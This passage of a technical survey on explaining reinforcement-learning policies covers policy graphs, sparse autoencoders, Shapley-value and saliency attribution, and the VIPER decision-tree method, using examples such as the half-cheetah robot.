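Here c is the set of states, q_{f0} and p_{f0} are the average value and share of the states without feature f, and q_{f1} and p_{f1} are the average value and share of the states with it. The method splits the set with the highest absolute score and repeats until every score is below a threshold. The features used in the splits define each group exactly.

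The square root makes the method insensitive to rare situations. If half the states have a feature, a value difference of more than 2 passes a threshold of 1, but if only 1% have it, the difference has to exceed 10. A feature that marks the few states where a robot is about to fall could therefore go unused.

The initial sorting by action is essential because some very different states have the same value. A pendulum swinging clockwise has the same value as its mirror image swinging anticlockwise, but needs the opposite torque. If actions are continuous, the analyst has to group them before sorting the states. Three levels per torque (backward, roughly zero, forward) give 3⁶ = 729 combinations for the half-cheetah, before the method splits on any feature. Clustering the recorded torques would give fewer starting sets, but they would probably be broad, since the six torques vary almost independently.

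Computing time is less of a problem. Dividing each of the half-cheetah's 17 measurements into ten bins takes nine thresholds per measurement, which gives 153 yes-or-no features. The running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the square of the number of features, so a log of 100,000 transitions requires a few billion simple operations.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on an artificial manufacturing task in which each feature records whether the agent has a certain item, and each action is an attempt to make one. With 15 items, the method identified which features mattered in a state with over 93% accuracy when given a tenth of the non-terminal states. The largest version had 30 items and about a billion states, and the graphs grew much more slowly than the number of states. But the log for this test covered half of all non-terminal states, about 268 million in the largest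 version, and no robot's log covers close to half of its 10¹⁷ cells.

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) replaces the splitting rule with clustering, so the inputs can be continuous. It records fewer than 500 steps, adds artificial points spread uniformly over the space, and trains a decision tree to separate the real points from the artificial ones. Branches with mostly real points become the groups. The data for each step include the action and the value, to discourage the tree from merging states that look similar but the policy treats differently. Cutting the tree at different heights gives coarser or finer graphs.

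This clustering may work less well with many inputs. Uniform points in 17 dimensions almost never land near states a robot visits, so a few cuts could separate the uniform points from the visited states without dividing the visited states into useful groups. McCalmon and colleagues didn't test a problem that large. Their continuous tasks were the car in the valley, a pole balancing on a cart, and a simulated lunar lander, all with a short list of actions.

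CAPS also labels the groups with simple descriptions supplied by the user, such as "on the left slope" or "moving right slowly". It attaches the descriptions that hold in a large enough share of a group's states and joins mutually exclusive ones with "or". One label for the cart and pole covers a cart that is moving left or right and is on the left or in the middle. A label that excludes so little suggests that the group is too coarse, at least for those features.

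*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) describes an extended version that adds the expected number of remaining steps and the probability of failure to each node. For the car in the valley, the node for being high on the left slope and moving left slowly has 47 expected remaining steps and no risk of failure. The policy always lets the car coast there, which would puzzle anyone who expected the car to drive straight at the hill on the right.

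McCalmon and colleagues also tested whether such graphs help people. They showed online workers a picture of the car and asked them to find the matching node and predict the next action. Of the 46 responses from people with a CAPS graph, 70% had both answers right, compared with 16% for an earlier clustering method and 3% for an Abstract Policy Graph. The paper's headline figures of 80% and 10% come from the 20 responses per method that took the longest. The competing graphs had no verbal labels, so the labels may explain much of the gap. The test is good evidence for naming the groups, but not for any particular way of forming them.

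### Keeping only the important states

In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) dealt with a continuous problem by discarding most of its states. Their program, PolicyExplainer, lets users ask why a policy took an action, why it didn't take another, and when it takes a given action. One test problem was a simulated HIV treatment with six continuous measurements, including the amount of free virus and the numbers of healthy and infected immune cells. The policy could give either of two kinds of drug, both, or neither. The researchers kept the 568 states that an importance function ranked highest and fitted a decision tree to the policy's choices in them. Each leaf of the tree covers a region of the state space, and the conditions defining that region can answer a "why" question.

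The tree matched the policy in at least 99% of cases, but only on the states used to fit it. Mishra and colleagues overfitted it deliberately because they reasoned that they had the complete set of states. That is true of their two small grid problems, but 568 states are a tiny part of a six-dimensional continuous space, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how well the tree matches the policy for a patient whose measurements fall between those states. Selecting by importance also leaves out routine treatment decisions. Mishra and colleagues list scaling to large state and action spaces as a limitation.

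To answer "why not the other drug?", PolicyExplainer finds the nearest state in which the policy does choose that drug and compares the two rules. With continuous actions such as torques, the program would also need a tolerance for what counts as the same action.

### Grouping by where the policy goes

Grouping states by action can split a simple plan across many groups. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that crosses four connected rooms to reach a goal. Sorting positions by the next move (up, down, left or right) produces groups that cross room boundaries. Luss and colleagues instead group positions together when the policy is likely to move between them, and the resulting groups match the four rooms almost exactly. Within each group they pick out strategic states, which lie on many of the most likely paths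 out of the group. In this example the strategic states are the doorways, so the explanation is that the agent is heading for a certain door.

In a user study with 32 valid responses, participants judged whether a small Pac-Man agent was trying to eat food or hunt the ghost. They did significantly better when shown strategic states than when shown decision-tree rules. They found fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the decision-tree explanations.

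All four test problems were games with a short list of moves. For large games, the method considers only states within N moves of the current one. With M possible actions, there can be as many as Mᴺ of these. In Pac-Man there are far fewer because many routes lead to the same position, but continuous states don't coincide in this way. With only 13 extreme actions for the half-cheetah, six steps (about one stride) lead to 4.8 million states, and the method needs a path length for every pair of them. Luss and colleagues leave continuous states to future work.

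Davoodi and Komeili avoided the problem of listing actions by leaving them out of their graph, where an arrow means only that some action led from one group of states to another. To explain a given moment, the method collects all groups reachable within a few steps, marks the risky ones, and fits a linear model that separates them from the safe ones. The model's weights show which changes in the state lead towards danger. In one state of the two-legged walker, the weights showed that an increase in the angle and speed of the front hip joint would make the robot fall forward.

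This is the only one of these graph methods that its developers tested on a robot with continuous actions. An engineer can use it to see which movement is dangerous, but not which torque produces that movement. It also explains the dangers around the robot more than the policy's own choices, since the graph can come from a different agent's log. But recording transitions has a clear advantage over varying inputs one at a time. In a small maze, LIME, a standard attribution method, indicated danger to the agent's right, where there was lava behind a wall. The transition graph contained no risky state within ten steps, because the agent could not walk through the wall.

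The graphs became less useful as the number of inputs grew. Each node held an average of about 100 recorded steps for a lunar lander with eight inputs, four for the walker with 24, and 1.6 for hospital patients described by 47 health measurements. The patient graph was therefore hardly shorter than the data. The lander's nodes held the most steps even though its merging radius was 0.1 instead of 0.2, and a smaller radius normally produces more nodes.

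| Method | How it forms groups | Largest or hardest test | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topin and Veloso | By action, then by effect on value | 30 on/off inputs | List of 30 |
| CAPS | By clustering | Lander with 8 mostly continuous inputs | Short list |
| PolicyExplainer | By a tree fitted to 568 selected states | 6 continuous inputs | List of 4 |
| Luss and colleagues | By likely paths under the policy | Small video games | Short list |
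| Davoodi and Komeili | By distance between states | Walker with 24 inputs | Continuous, but not shown in the graph |

Yasui and colleagues found ten phases in the half-cheetah's stride, which shows that using transitions to choose the groups can also work for a controller that outputs six continuous torques instead of choosing from a list of actions.

### Groups learned from the network's activations

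A camera image has no readable features to group by. A single pixel means little, and a slight camera movement can change thousands of pixels even when the situation is the same. We can instead group moments by the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Images that the network processes similarly should then be close together.

For policies with a memory, researchers have compressed the memory and the observations into a small set of codes and turned these into a finite state machine, a graph in which each node has a fixed action. Saulières counts two such works among nine that imitate a policy with a graph. Such a graph can show that a policy repeats a cycle, but *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the codes are hard to interpret. A person still has to name each node by looking at the images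 behind it.

Activations don't necessarily give a short description either. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024) grouped whole runs of the car in the valley by their activations. The problem has only two inputs, but there were so many clusters that the results needed two plots. The clusters still helped to find faults, such as regions where the policy switched inconsistently between behaviours. The researchers changed the policy's actions in one of these regions to test whether the switching made the result worse.

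Most recent work on camera-guided robots uses sparse autoencoders. These robots run vision-language-action policies, large networks that take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the usual reason for not reading the activations directly: the network represents far more quantities than a layer has activations, so each activation mixes several quantities, and one quantity, such as the gripper's action, is spread over several activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the original activations from them. If training succeeds, each feature tracks one quantity.

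*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained such an autoencoder on activations from 500 recorded attempts at robot tasks, to look for patterns linked to success and failure. It has 2,048 features and keeps the 64 most active ones (about 3%) at each moment. Unlike the nodes of a policy graph, these features are overlapping categories, because one moment can belong to 64 of them. A list of 64 features is much shorter than an image with tens of thousands of numbers, but for the half-cheetah it would be longer than the 17 measurements it was supposed to explain.

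A feature that reconstructs the activations well may be unrelated to behaviour. For a game with discrete moves, *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this by also training the features to predict the policy's action preferences. For a robot, one could train them to predict the torques instead. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares the features with events that researchers identified in the recorded runs without using the autoencoder. It also warns against assuming that the features will be cleanly separated, since a robot can complete a task without learning any general concept of it.

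### Checking whether a group hides different actions

The main objection to all these methods is that a group can merge states in which the policy acts differently, as the three-group pendulum did. CAPS checks for this when it chooses the height of its tree. It picks the height l that minimises

$$\zeta(C_l) + \frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c \in C_l} H(\Pi_c) + \alpha\,|C_l|$$

where C_l is the set of groups at that height. The first term, ζ, measures how badly the graph's transitions predict the values of the groups. H is the entropy of the actions in a group, which is zero if the policy always takes the same action there and largest if it takes all actions equally often. The last term penalises the number of groups, and α sets how strongly. The entropy is averaged over groups, not states, so one large mixed group can hide among many small uniform ones.

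Entropy doesn't carry over directly to torques. Every state has a slightly different torque, so 50 states count as 50 different actions however similar they are. A natural replacement is the share of the variation in the actions that remains inside the groups:

$$U = \frac{\sum_g \sum_{s \in g} \lVert a(s) - \bar a_g \rVert^2}{\sum_s \lVert a(s) - \bar a \rVert^2}$$

Here a(s) is the policy's action in state s, ā_g is the average action in group g, and ā is the average over all states. U is 0 if the policy takes the same action in every state within a group, and 1 if knowing a state's group does not help predict the action. If we treat the small corrections near the top as zero, U for the pendulum is almost exactly 1 with three groups, 0.04 with five and 0 with six.

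Although 0.04 is small, all of it comes from the ten steps in the "high, anticlockwise" group, where the average torque is wrong at every step. The spread should therefore be reported for each group, and for a robot also for each joint. It's also best to calculate the group averages from some episodes and the spread from others, because U always reaches zero on the data used for the averages once every state has its own group.

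For a robot with many joints, reducing the spread takes many groups. The half-cheetah's states vary in about 6.6 directions. If the torques change smoothly along all of them, halving the spread means halving each group's width in every direction. This takes 2^6.6, or roughly 97, times as many groups, so ten phases would become almost a thousand. A readable graph will therefore describe the order of the phases much better than the torques within them.

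Even when the actions in a group have a small spread, their average can be a poor summary. The corrections that keep the pendulum upright are tiny and average zero, so they barely affect U, but a motor that applied their average would let the rod fall. The analyst can find such groups by running the policy in a simulator, replacing its actions in one group at a time with that group's average, and measuring how much the return drops.

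## Measuring how much each input contributed to an action

A label such as "airborne" shows where a half-cheetah state falls in the stride, but not why the front foot received a strongly negative torque at that moment. Feature attribution tries to explain a single action by scoring each input's contribution. A person can read all 17 scores in a minute. The difficulty is deciding what it means to remove an input from a network that always needs all 17.

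### Gradients and perturbations

The simplest score is a derivative, which measures how fast a torque changes when one input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. The derivatives for all 17 inputs form the gradient. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for one torque, so the six torques take six passes. The derivatives are not directly comparable, since one may be per radian and another per metre per second. Multiplying each derivative by its input's usual variation corrects for this.

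Perturbation methods change an input by a larger amount. For example, the analyst replaces the body's pitch with its average value and records how much the torque changes. This takes one run of the network per input, plus one for the unaltered state.

Taking derivatives and resetting one input at a time can both miss inputs that matter. Suppose a torque is the sum of the body's pitch and its pitching rate, limited to between −1 and 1. Both measurements are normally 0 but are now 1.2, so the torque is 1. The derivatives are zero because a small change in either measurement leaves the sum above the limit. Resetting either measurement to 0 also leaves the torque at 1, because the other is still 1.2, but resetting both reduces the torque to 0.

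LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, changes several inputs at once. It makes many altered copies of the state, runs the policy on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. In the example, LIME would pick up the joint effect only if some of its copies had low values for both measurements. The scores therefore depend on how widely the copies are spread, which the user has to choose.

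### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats. No party has a majority alone, but any two together do. If the parties join a coalition in random order, the second to join always completes the majority, and each party comes second in a third of the orders. All three therefore have a Shapley value of 1/3, even though one has only two seats.

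For a policy, the inputs are the players and the torque is what they produce together. Let v(C) be the torque to expect when only the inputs in the subset C are known. The Shapley value of input i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where F is the set of all n inputs and |C| is the number of inputs in C. The bracket is the change in the expected torque when input i becomes known in addition to those in C. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. In the example with the torque limit, if resetting a measurement to 0 counts as not knowing it, each measurement adds 1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Both get a score of 0.5.

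Shapley values are the only scores that meet these four conditions. The scores add up to the difference between the actual torque and the torque expected when no input is known. Inputs that always make the same difference get the same score, and an input that never makes a difference gets zero. The scores for a weighted sum of two outputs are the same weighted sum of the two outputs' scores.

The scores explain how an action differs from the policy's average action, so they can't explain the average itself. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a game agent took the same action throughout its recorded runs and its Shapley values were negligible. Similarly, if a motor holds a steady torque against gravity, the scores for that torque will add up to zero, however important it is.

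The formula uses v(C) for each of the 2ⁿ subsets C, and each v(C) is an average over states. Beechey and Şimşek therefore give the amount of computation for one exact explanation as 2ⁿ times the number of states.

Sampling makes the calculation manageable. The analyst puts the inputs in random order, starts from a random recorded state, and switches the inputs one by one to their values in the state under study. Each ordering takes 18 runs and gives one estimate for all 17 inputs, so 1,000 orderings take 18,000 runs instead of the 131 million needed to fill in every subset 1,000 times. The random error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of orderings, whatever the number of inputs. KernelSHAP, a widely used alternative from the SHAP package, gets all the scores at once by fitting a linear model to sampled subsets. It is a version of LIME whose weights make the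 coefficients equal the Shapley values.

The number of subsets is therefore a smaller obstacle than it first appears. The meaning of v(C) is still a problem, because the procedure just described mixes the values of two different states.

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) uses both gradients and SHAP to explain a controller for industrial compressed air. An analyst who has scores for many states can read them in several ways. Averages show which inputs matter consistently, such as the pressure or the demand forecast. A plot of each input's score against its value shows whether the response is linear, levels off or changes direction, which an engineer can compare with the physics. A breakdown of a single decision helps explain unusual cases.

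### What to attribute when the action is a vector

A policy for a game gives each move a probability, and attribution can divide that probability among the inputs. Exact torques have no such probabilities, so Beechey and colleagues divide the average action the policy would take in the state. For a policy without randomness, this average is the action it takes.

Six torques then have six separate sets of 17 scores. The extra sets take almost no extra computation, because every run of the network produces all six torques, but they don't show how the torques work together. The condition on weighted sums helps only with weighted sums of torques. For example, the scores for the difference between the two thigh torques are the differences between the scores already computed for each. A product of torques or the squared effort needs a separate calculation.

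If the policy adds random noise to its torques, another option is to attribute the probability density of the whole action. This gives one score per input instead of six, but the score is hard to interpret. The density is highest at the average action, so it drops when the average moves away from the action taken, whether the torque increases or decreases. It also drops quickly. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the density of a single torque is 4.0 at the average, 0.04 if the average shifts by 0.3, and 0.00001 if it shifts by 0.5. Both shifts remove nearly all of the density, so the score is almost the same for both.

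A third candidate is the value estimate, the return that the agent's network predicts. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores each input's contribution to this estimate in continuous control tasks, but it also uses the scores to steer training, so the method is not purely post-hoc. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows why it's a mistake to read such scores as reasons for an action. In a small grid world where north is the best move from every square, the expected return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. Knowing the vertical position changes neither the agent's move nor the return it gets, yet in a lower square this input scores −0.5 because it lowers the predicted return from the average of 8.5 to 8.

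Scores for the value estimate can also miss inputs that matter to the action. In noughts and crosses, when the agent has to block a line, the opponent's two marks in that line matter. But a perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted return is zero in every position and all nine squares get a score of zero. The scores explain a prediction that assumes the agent will continue to see all its inputs.

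Beechey and colleagues attribute the return itself by letting the policy act on partial information in the state under study and on full information everywhere else. An input can then affect the action without affecting the return. If two routes through a city are equally long, a road sign may change which way a car turns, but its score for the length of the trip is zero. A continuous state almost never recurs, so for the half-cheetah this method would alter only one of 1,000 actions. Most scores would probably be close to zero, except in states where one wrong torque makes the robot stumble.

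### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a policy has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are always equal and average zero. Its action is a = 2·x1, so x2 has no effect. When both inputs are 0.5, the action is 1.

The scores depend on how the analyst fills in a missing input. With independent removal, the analyst draws the missing value from the whole log, regardless of the remaining inputs. With the conditional approach, the analyst draws it only from states that agree with those inputs.

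| | Independent removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected action, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Expected action, only x1 known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected action, only x2 known | 0 | 1 |
| Expected action, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score of x2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The results differ because of the third row. With independent removal, x2 gives no information about x1, so the expected action stays at zero. With conditional removal, x2 = 0.5 implies x1 = 0.5, so the action must be 1. Either input alone is enough to predict the action, so they share the credit equally.

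Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure different things. The independent scores show which input the policy uses. An engineer needs to know this if one of two duplicate sensors might fail, because a fault in x1 would change the action and a fault in x2 would not. The conditional scores show which measurements carry the information that the action depends on. Someone who wants to predict the controller's action from a single sensor could use either one.

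Independent removal runs the policy on states that never occur, such as x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.3. This does no harm when we know the formula, but a trained network's formula is unknown, and training constrains it only in states where x1 and x2 are equal. For example, a = 102·x1 − 100·x2 gives the same action as a = 2·x1 in every state the agent reaches, but independent removal would give the first formula scores of 51 and −50. Gradients have the same weakness, since changing x1 while holding x2 fixed also makes them unequal. For the first formula, the gradients would be 102 and −100. The conditional scores are 0.5 each for both formulas.

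A real network is unlikely to be that extreme, but the example shows how independent scores can depend on behaviour in off-distribution states. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach for this reason. The main argument for independent removal is that only it guarantees a score of zero for an input the policy ignores. They acknowledge this, but reply that networks tend to use every available input at least slightly, so the guarantee seldom applies.

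When inputs move together, it often helps to treat them as a single input. The pair x1 and x2 gets a score of 1 under either approach. Grouping also reduces the number of subsets. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) studies policies that make legged robots copy a reference motion, which reaches the policy through two encoders, networks that compress the motion in different ways. With two players there are only four combinations, so the Shapley values are exact:

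$$\phi_w = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\big(e(\{w,v\}) - e(\{v\})\big) + \big(e(\{w\}) - e(\emptyset)\big)\big]$$

Here w is a wavelet-based encoder, v is an unstructured encoder, and e measures performance with only the listed encoders intact. To disable an encoder, the researchers shuffled its output among 1,000 simulated robots at every control step. The scores therefore measure each encoder's contribution to performance over whole runs instead of to a single action. A humanoid's performance depended mainly on the unstructured encoder, and a four-legged robot's depended mainly on the wavelet encoder.

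Another experiment supports these scores. Giving the wavelet encoder more detailed output substantially improved the four-legged robot's tracking but left the humanoid's largely unchanged. This evidence is useful because disabling one encoder by shuffling can combine information from two different motions, producing an input outside the training distribution.

### A robot arm with continuous commands

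*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) applies SHAP to a policy that controls a real robot arm to move a lever to a target angle. The policy has eight inputs: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Three of its four continuous outputs move the shoulder, elbow and wrist, and the sign of the fourth determines whether the gripper opens or closes. SHAP gives each input a score for each output, so there are 32 scores per decision.

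The inputs overlap, because the joint angles largely determine where the gripper is. The researchers compared KernelSHAP, which removes inputs independently, with causal SHAP, which also accounts for how one input affects another. To compute v(C), causal SHAP estimates what would happen if someone forced the inputs in C to their current values. In the example with two equal inputs, suppose that x1 is a joint angle and x2 is a position that follows from it. Forcing x2 to 0.5 would not move the joint, so x1 gets all the credit. If x2 determined x1 instead, each would get half.

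The researchers had to specify the order of influence themselves, and they put the joint angles before the distances, with the lever's current angle last. The two methods gave noticeably different explanations of the same decisions. While the arm was pulling the lever, KernelSHAP gave the two distances over half of the total credit for three of the four outputs. Causal SHAP generally gave more to the joint angles.

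Remman and colleagues prefer the causal version because a policy that controls the joints needs their positions. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't test the scores. They analysed three moments from 15 episodes and did not check, for example, whether a wrong joint reading would disturb the arm more than a wrong distance. One result also counts against the causal version. At the moment of grasping, it ranked the lever's current angle lowest overall, although the policy needs the lever's position to grasp it. The researchers suspect that credit had moved to inputs earlier in the order.

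The software required some additional assumptions. The target angle had to be given a place in the order even though it affects none of the other inputs, and the joints had to be treated as a cause of the gripper's opening.

Only the sign of the gripper command matters, so an input that moves the command from −0.9 to −0.2 gets a large score without changing what the gripper does. For such an output, it would make more sense to measure how much each input contributed to the choice between opening and closing.

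### FastSVERL

The sampling method has to start again for every new state. Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL instead trains networks that can immediately produce the scores for any state. It uses the conditional approach and is named after Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), an earlier framework by Beechey and colleagues.

The first network learns to predict the policy's action when some inputs are hidden. Training uses states that the policy visits. For each one, the method draws a random subset C, replaces all other inputs with a value outside their normal range, and trains the network to output the probability that the policy really gives to an action:

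$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\,\big|\pi(s,a) - \hat\pi(s,a \mid C;\beta)\big|^2$$

Here π is the policy, π̂ is the new network and β is its coefficients. The network can't be right every time, because many states look the same once some inputs are hidden. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the policy's average action over those states, which is the v(C) of the conditional approach. In the example of two equal inputs, a network given only x2 = 0.5 would learn to predict an action of 1. The policy only processes real states, so the problem of impossible inputs doesn't arise.

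The second network takes a complete state and outputs one score per input. Its training relies on the fact that Shapley values are the best additive approximation to v, in a weighted sense. For a random subset, the scores of the inputs in it should add up to the change that those inputs produce:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\,\Big|\hat\pi(s,a \mid C) - \hat\pi(s,a \mid \emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat\phi_i(s,a;\theta)\Big|^2$$

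The method draws very small and very large subsets more often than medium-sized ones. With 17 inputs, almost a third of the draws have exactly one input known or exactly one hidden, although only 34 of the 131,072 subsets do. After training, the method divides any difference between the sum of the scores and the correct total equally among the inputs.

Explaining the return requires another network to estimate it for every combination of state and subset. Beechey and Şimşek train one value network that takes the state being explained and the subset as additional inputs.

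A shortcut leaves out the first network. Whenever the second network's training needs v(C), the method picks one visited state that matches the current one on the inputs in C and uses the policy's action probability there. One state gives a poor estimate of the average, but the errors cancel out over many training steps. In a test on a small game, the shortcut halved the total training time and was as accurate as training with exact values of v. It also prevented the first network's errors from affecting the second.

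Most of the tests used the code-breaking game Mastermind. The smallest version has eight inputs and 53 states, few enough to compute the exact Shapley values for comparison. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for predicted actions, predicted returns and the Shapley values of the return, which corresponds to a typical error of less than 0.1. An error near that limit would not be negligible for action probabilities, because the eight scores for an action can add up to at most 1. Networks trained on the output of other networks were less accurate than those trained on exact values.

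The larger versions had 24, 30 and 36 inputs, and the largest had at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states. Training took about the same number of steps in all three, between 1.1 and 1.3 million for the first network and between 0.7 and 0.8 million for the second. This is encouraging for the amount of computation needed, but nobody could check the accuracy because computing the exact values was infeasible. The second network's training error measures only how closely it agrees with the first network.

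The researchers examined one explanation from the largest version. It gave most of the credit to the three most recent guesses, which were enough to narrow down the code, and almost none to the empty rows of the board. A sensible explanation should look like this, but one example is weak evidence about how accurate the 36 scores are across billions of states.

All of these experiments used discrete actions. Adapting the networks to torques looks simple, since the first could predict six average torques instead of action probabilities and the second could output 102 scores. Beechey and Şimşek say continuous states are the harder problem, because a sparse log gives a poor estimate of how often the policy visits each state.

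The shortcut can fail because practically no two states in a log of continuous measurements have exactly the same pitch. If it required exact matches, each state would match only itself, even with one input known. Then v(C) would equal the actual torque for every subset except the empty one, and all 17 inputs would get the same score. Allowing approximate matches solves this when one or two inputs are known, but not when ten are, because there are hardly any close neighbours in ten dimensions.

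The first network can fail in the same way if it memorises the recorded states and recognises each from a single precise value. An analyst can detect this by measuring the network's error on episodes left out of its training. Beechey and Şimşek suggest training another model to represent the distribution of states, which could fill the gaps in the log, but they didn't test this.

### Saliency maps for camera images

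Attribution for a policy that takes images as input usually produces a saliency map, a heat map over the picture that marks the regions that affected the output. A standard input for video games is a stack of four 84 × 84 images, or 28,224 numbers, so most perturbation methods change whole regions. Some cover a square with a single colour or blur a small circle. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and removes different combinations of them. Qian and colleagues instead compress the stack into 16 learned features before applying SHAP, which reduces the number of feature subsets to 65,536. But the learned features have no names, so a person still has to work out what each one responds to.

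People often read more into saliency maps than the maps can support. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about game-playing agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, such as by saying that it had recognised an object or was preparing for an event. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

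Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game itself instead of its pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and agents are famous for digging a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent is aiming at it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other, so it evidently depended on where the tunnel was. This refutes the general claim about tunnels, but they measured only the saliency map, not whether the agent still aimed at the moved tunnel.

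The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by fixing it or replacing it with random values. The agent collected less reward, and the size of the drop depended on the type of change, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27. The saliency map correctly showed that the score influenced the agent, but not how much a given change to the score would affect the reward.

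In the third test, enemies near the player appeared more salient than distant ones to people watching. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them. The evidence comes from one type of agent in two games, though the three types of map they tried gave similar results.

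*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares the faithfulness of maps from five methods on four games. One test replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, since a map that barely changes can't depend on what the network learned. All but the blurring method passed. Its maps depended little on the final layer, where the network computes its action values. The method adds up the changes in all the outputs, and the problem largely disappeared when the researchers measured only the chosen action's output. The same problem could arise with a saliency map that combines a robot's six torques into one number.

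The second test started from a completely obscured image and uncovered the pixels in order of saliency. If the map is right, the output for the original action should recover quickly. No method did well throughout, and how faithful a method looked depended on how the researchers obscured the image, a choice unrelated to the policy. In Pac-Man, maps made by covering squares in black scored 3.08 when the obscured image was also black, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When it consisted of random pixels, they scored 0.54 and the random maps scored 0.85. Results also differed between the value of the situation and the advantage of the chosen move.

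*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to continuous control. It includes a simulated car that sees camera images and outputs a speed and a steering angle. Yang and colleagues argue that the usual methods explain actions too precisely. If steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 avoids an oncoming car equally well, the difference needs no explanation. They train a mask that hides as much of the image as possible while keeping the reward the same, and compare it with a mask that keeps the action the same.

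The action mask kept both white edge lines and the yellow centre line, while the reward mask usually kept only the white line on the right. The researchers then removed the lines from the simulated road. Without the yellow line, the car drove about as well as before. Its performance dropped slightly without the left line and sharply without the right one. Atrey and colleagues had called for this kind of experiment, and the results support the reward mask as a description of what the car needs to drive well.

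The yellow line seems to help determine the car's precise steering angle, even if the car can do without it, so Yang and colleagues are probably wrong to call the attention to it irrelevant. When they removed the line, the action mask became worse at reproducing the car's exact commands, and when they added two more yellow lines, it became better. They also trained a new policy on a road with no yellow line and found that the action mask still highlighted the line, but a policy trained without yellow lines may still react to one. To settle the question, they would have to show this policy the same road with and without the line and compare its steering.

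## Replacing the neural network with a small set of rules

Attribution scores explain only one action at a time. An engineer can learn more from a set of rules that imitates the network, because a person can apply the rules to any state and a program can search them for mistakes. The rules have to be few enough to read, yet accurate enough to control the robot almost as well as the network does. This is often possible with two or three inputs, but the rule sets that make the half-cheetah run well contain thousands of numbers.

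### VIPER

Much of the work on turning networks into rules starts from VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues. It produces a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that each compare one input with a threshold. Every path through the questions ends in a leaf, which names an action. VIPER collects its states with DAgger, but before fitting each tree it redraws the table, picking each state with a probability proportional to

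$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here V(s) is the expected return if the original policy acts in state s, and the second term is the expected return after the worst possible action. The difference is the most that a single wrong action can reduce the expected return.

Suppose a table has 1,000 states. In 950 of them, the worst action lowers the return by 1 unit, and in the other 50 it lowers it by 100. Those 50 critical states make up 5% of the original table but 84% of the redrawn one. A tree-growing algorithm adds the questions that remove the most errors, so it now deals with the critical states first. Without the weights, it would use many questions to reproduce choices between actions that are almost equally good. Bastani and colleagues report trees about a tenth the size of DAgger's. Their trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and performed perfectly on the video game Pong (with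 positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels), a simplified version of Pong, and balancing a pole on a cart.

The weights also improve the performance bound, which becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1)$$

DAgger's bound has an extra factor u, the most reward that can be lost through one wrong action in any state. In VIPER's bound, ε_N already includes the reward lost through each mistake in the state where it occurs. If a surrogate errs in 1% of the ordinary states above and in none of the critical ones, the middle term for 1,000 steps is 9.5 in VIPER's bound. It is 950 in DAgger's, because the factor u weights every mistake as if it had happened in a critical state.

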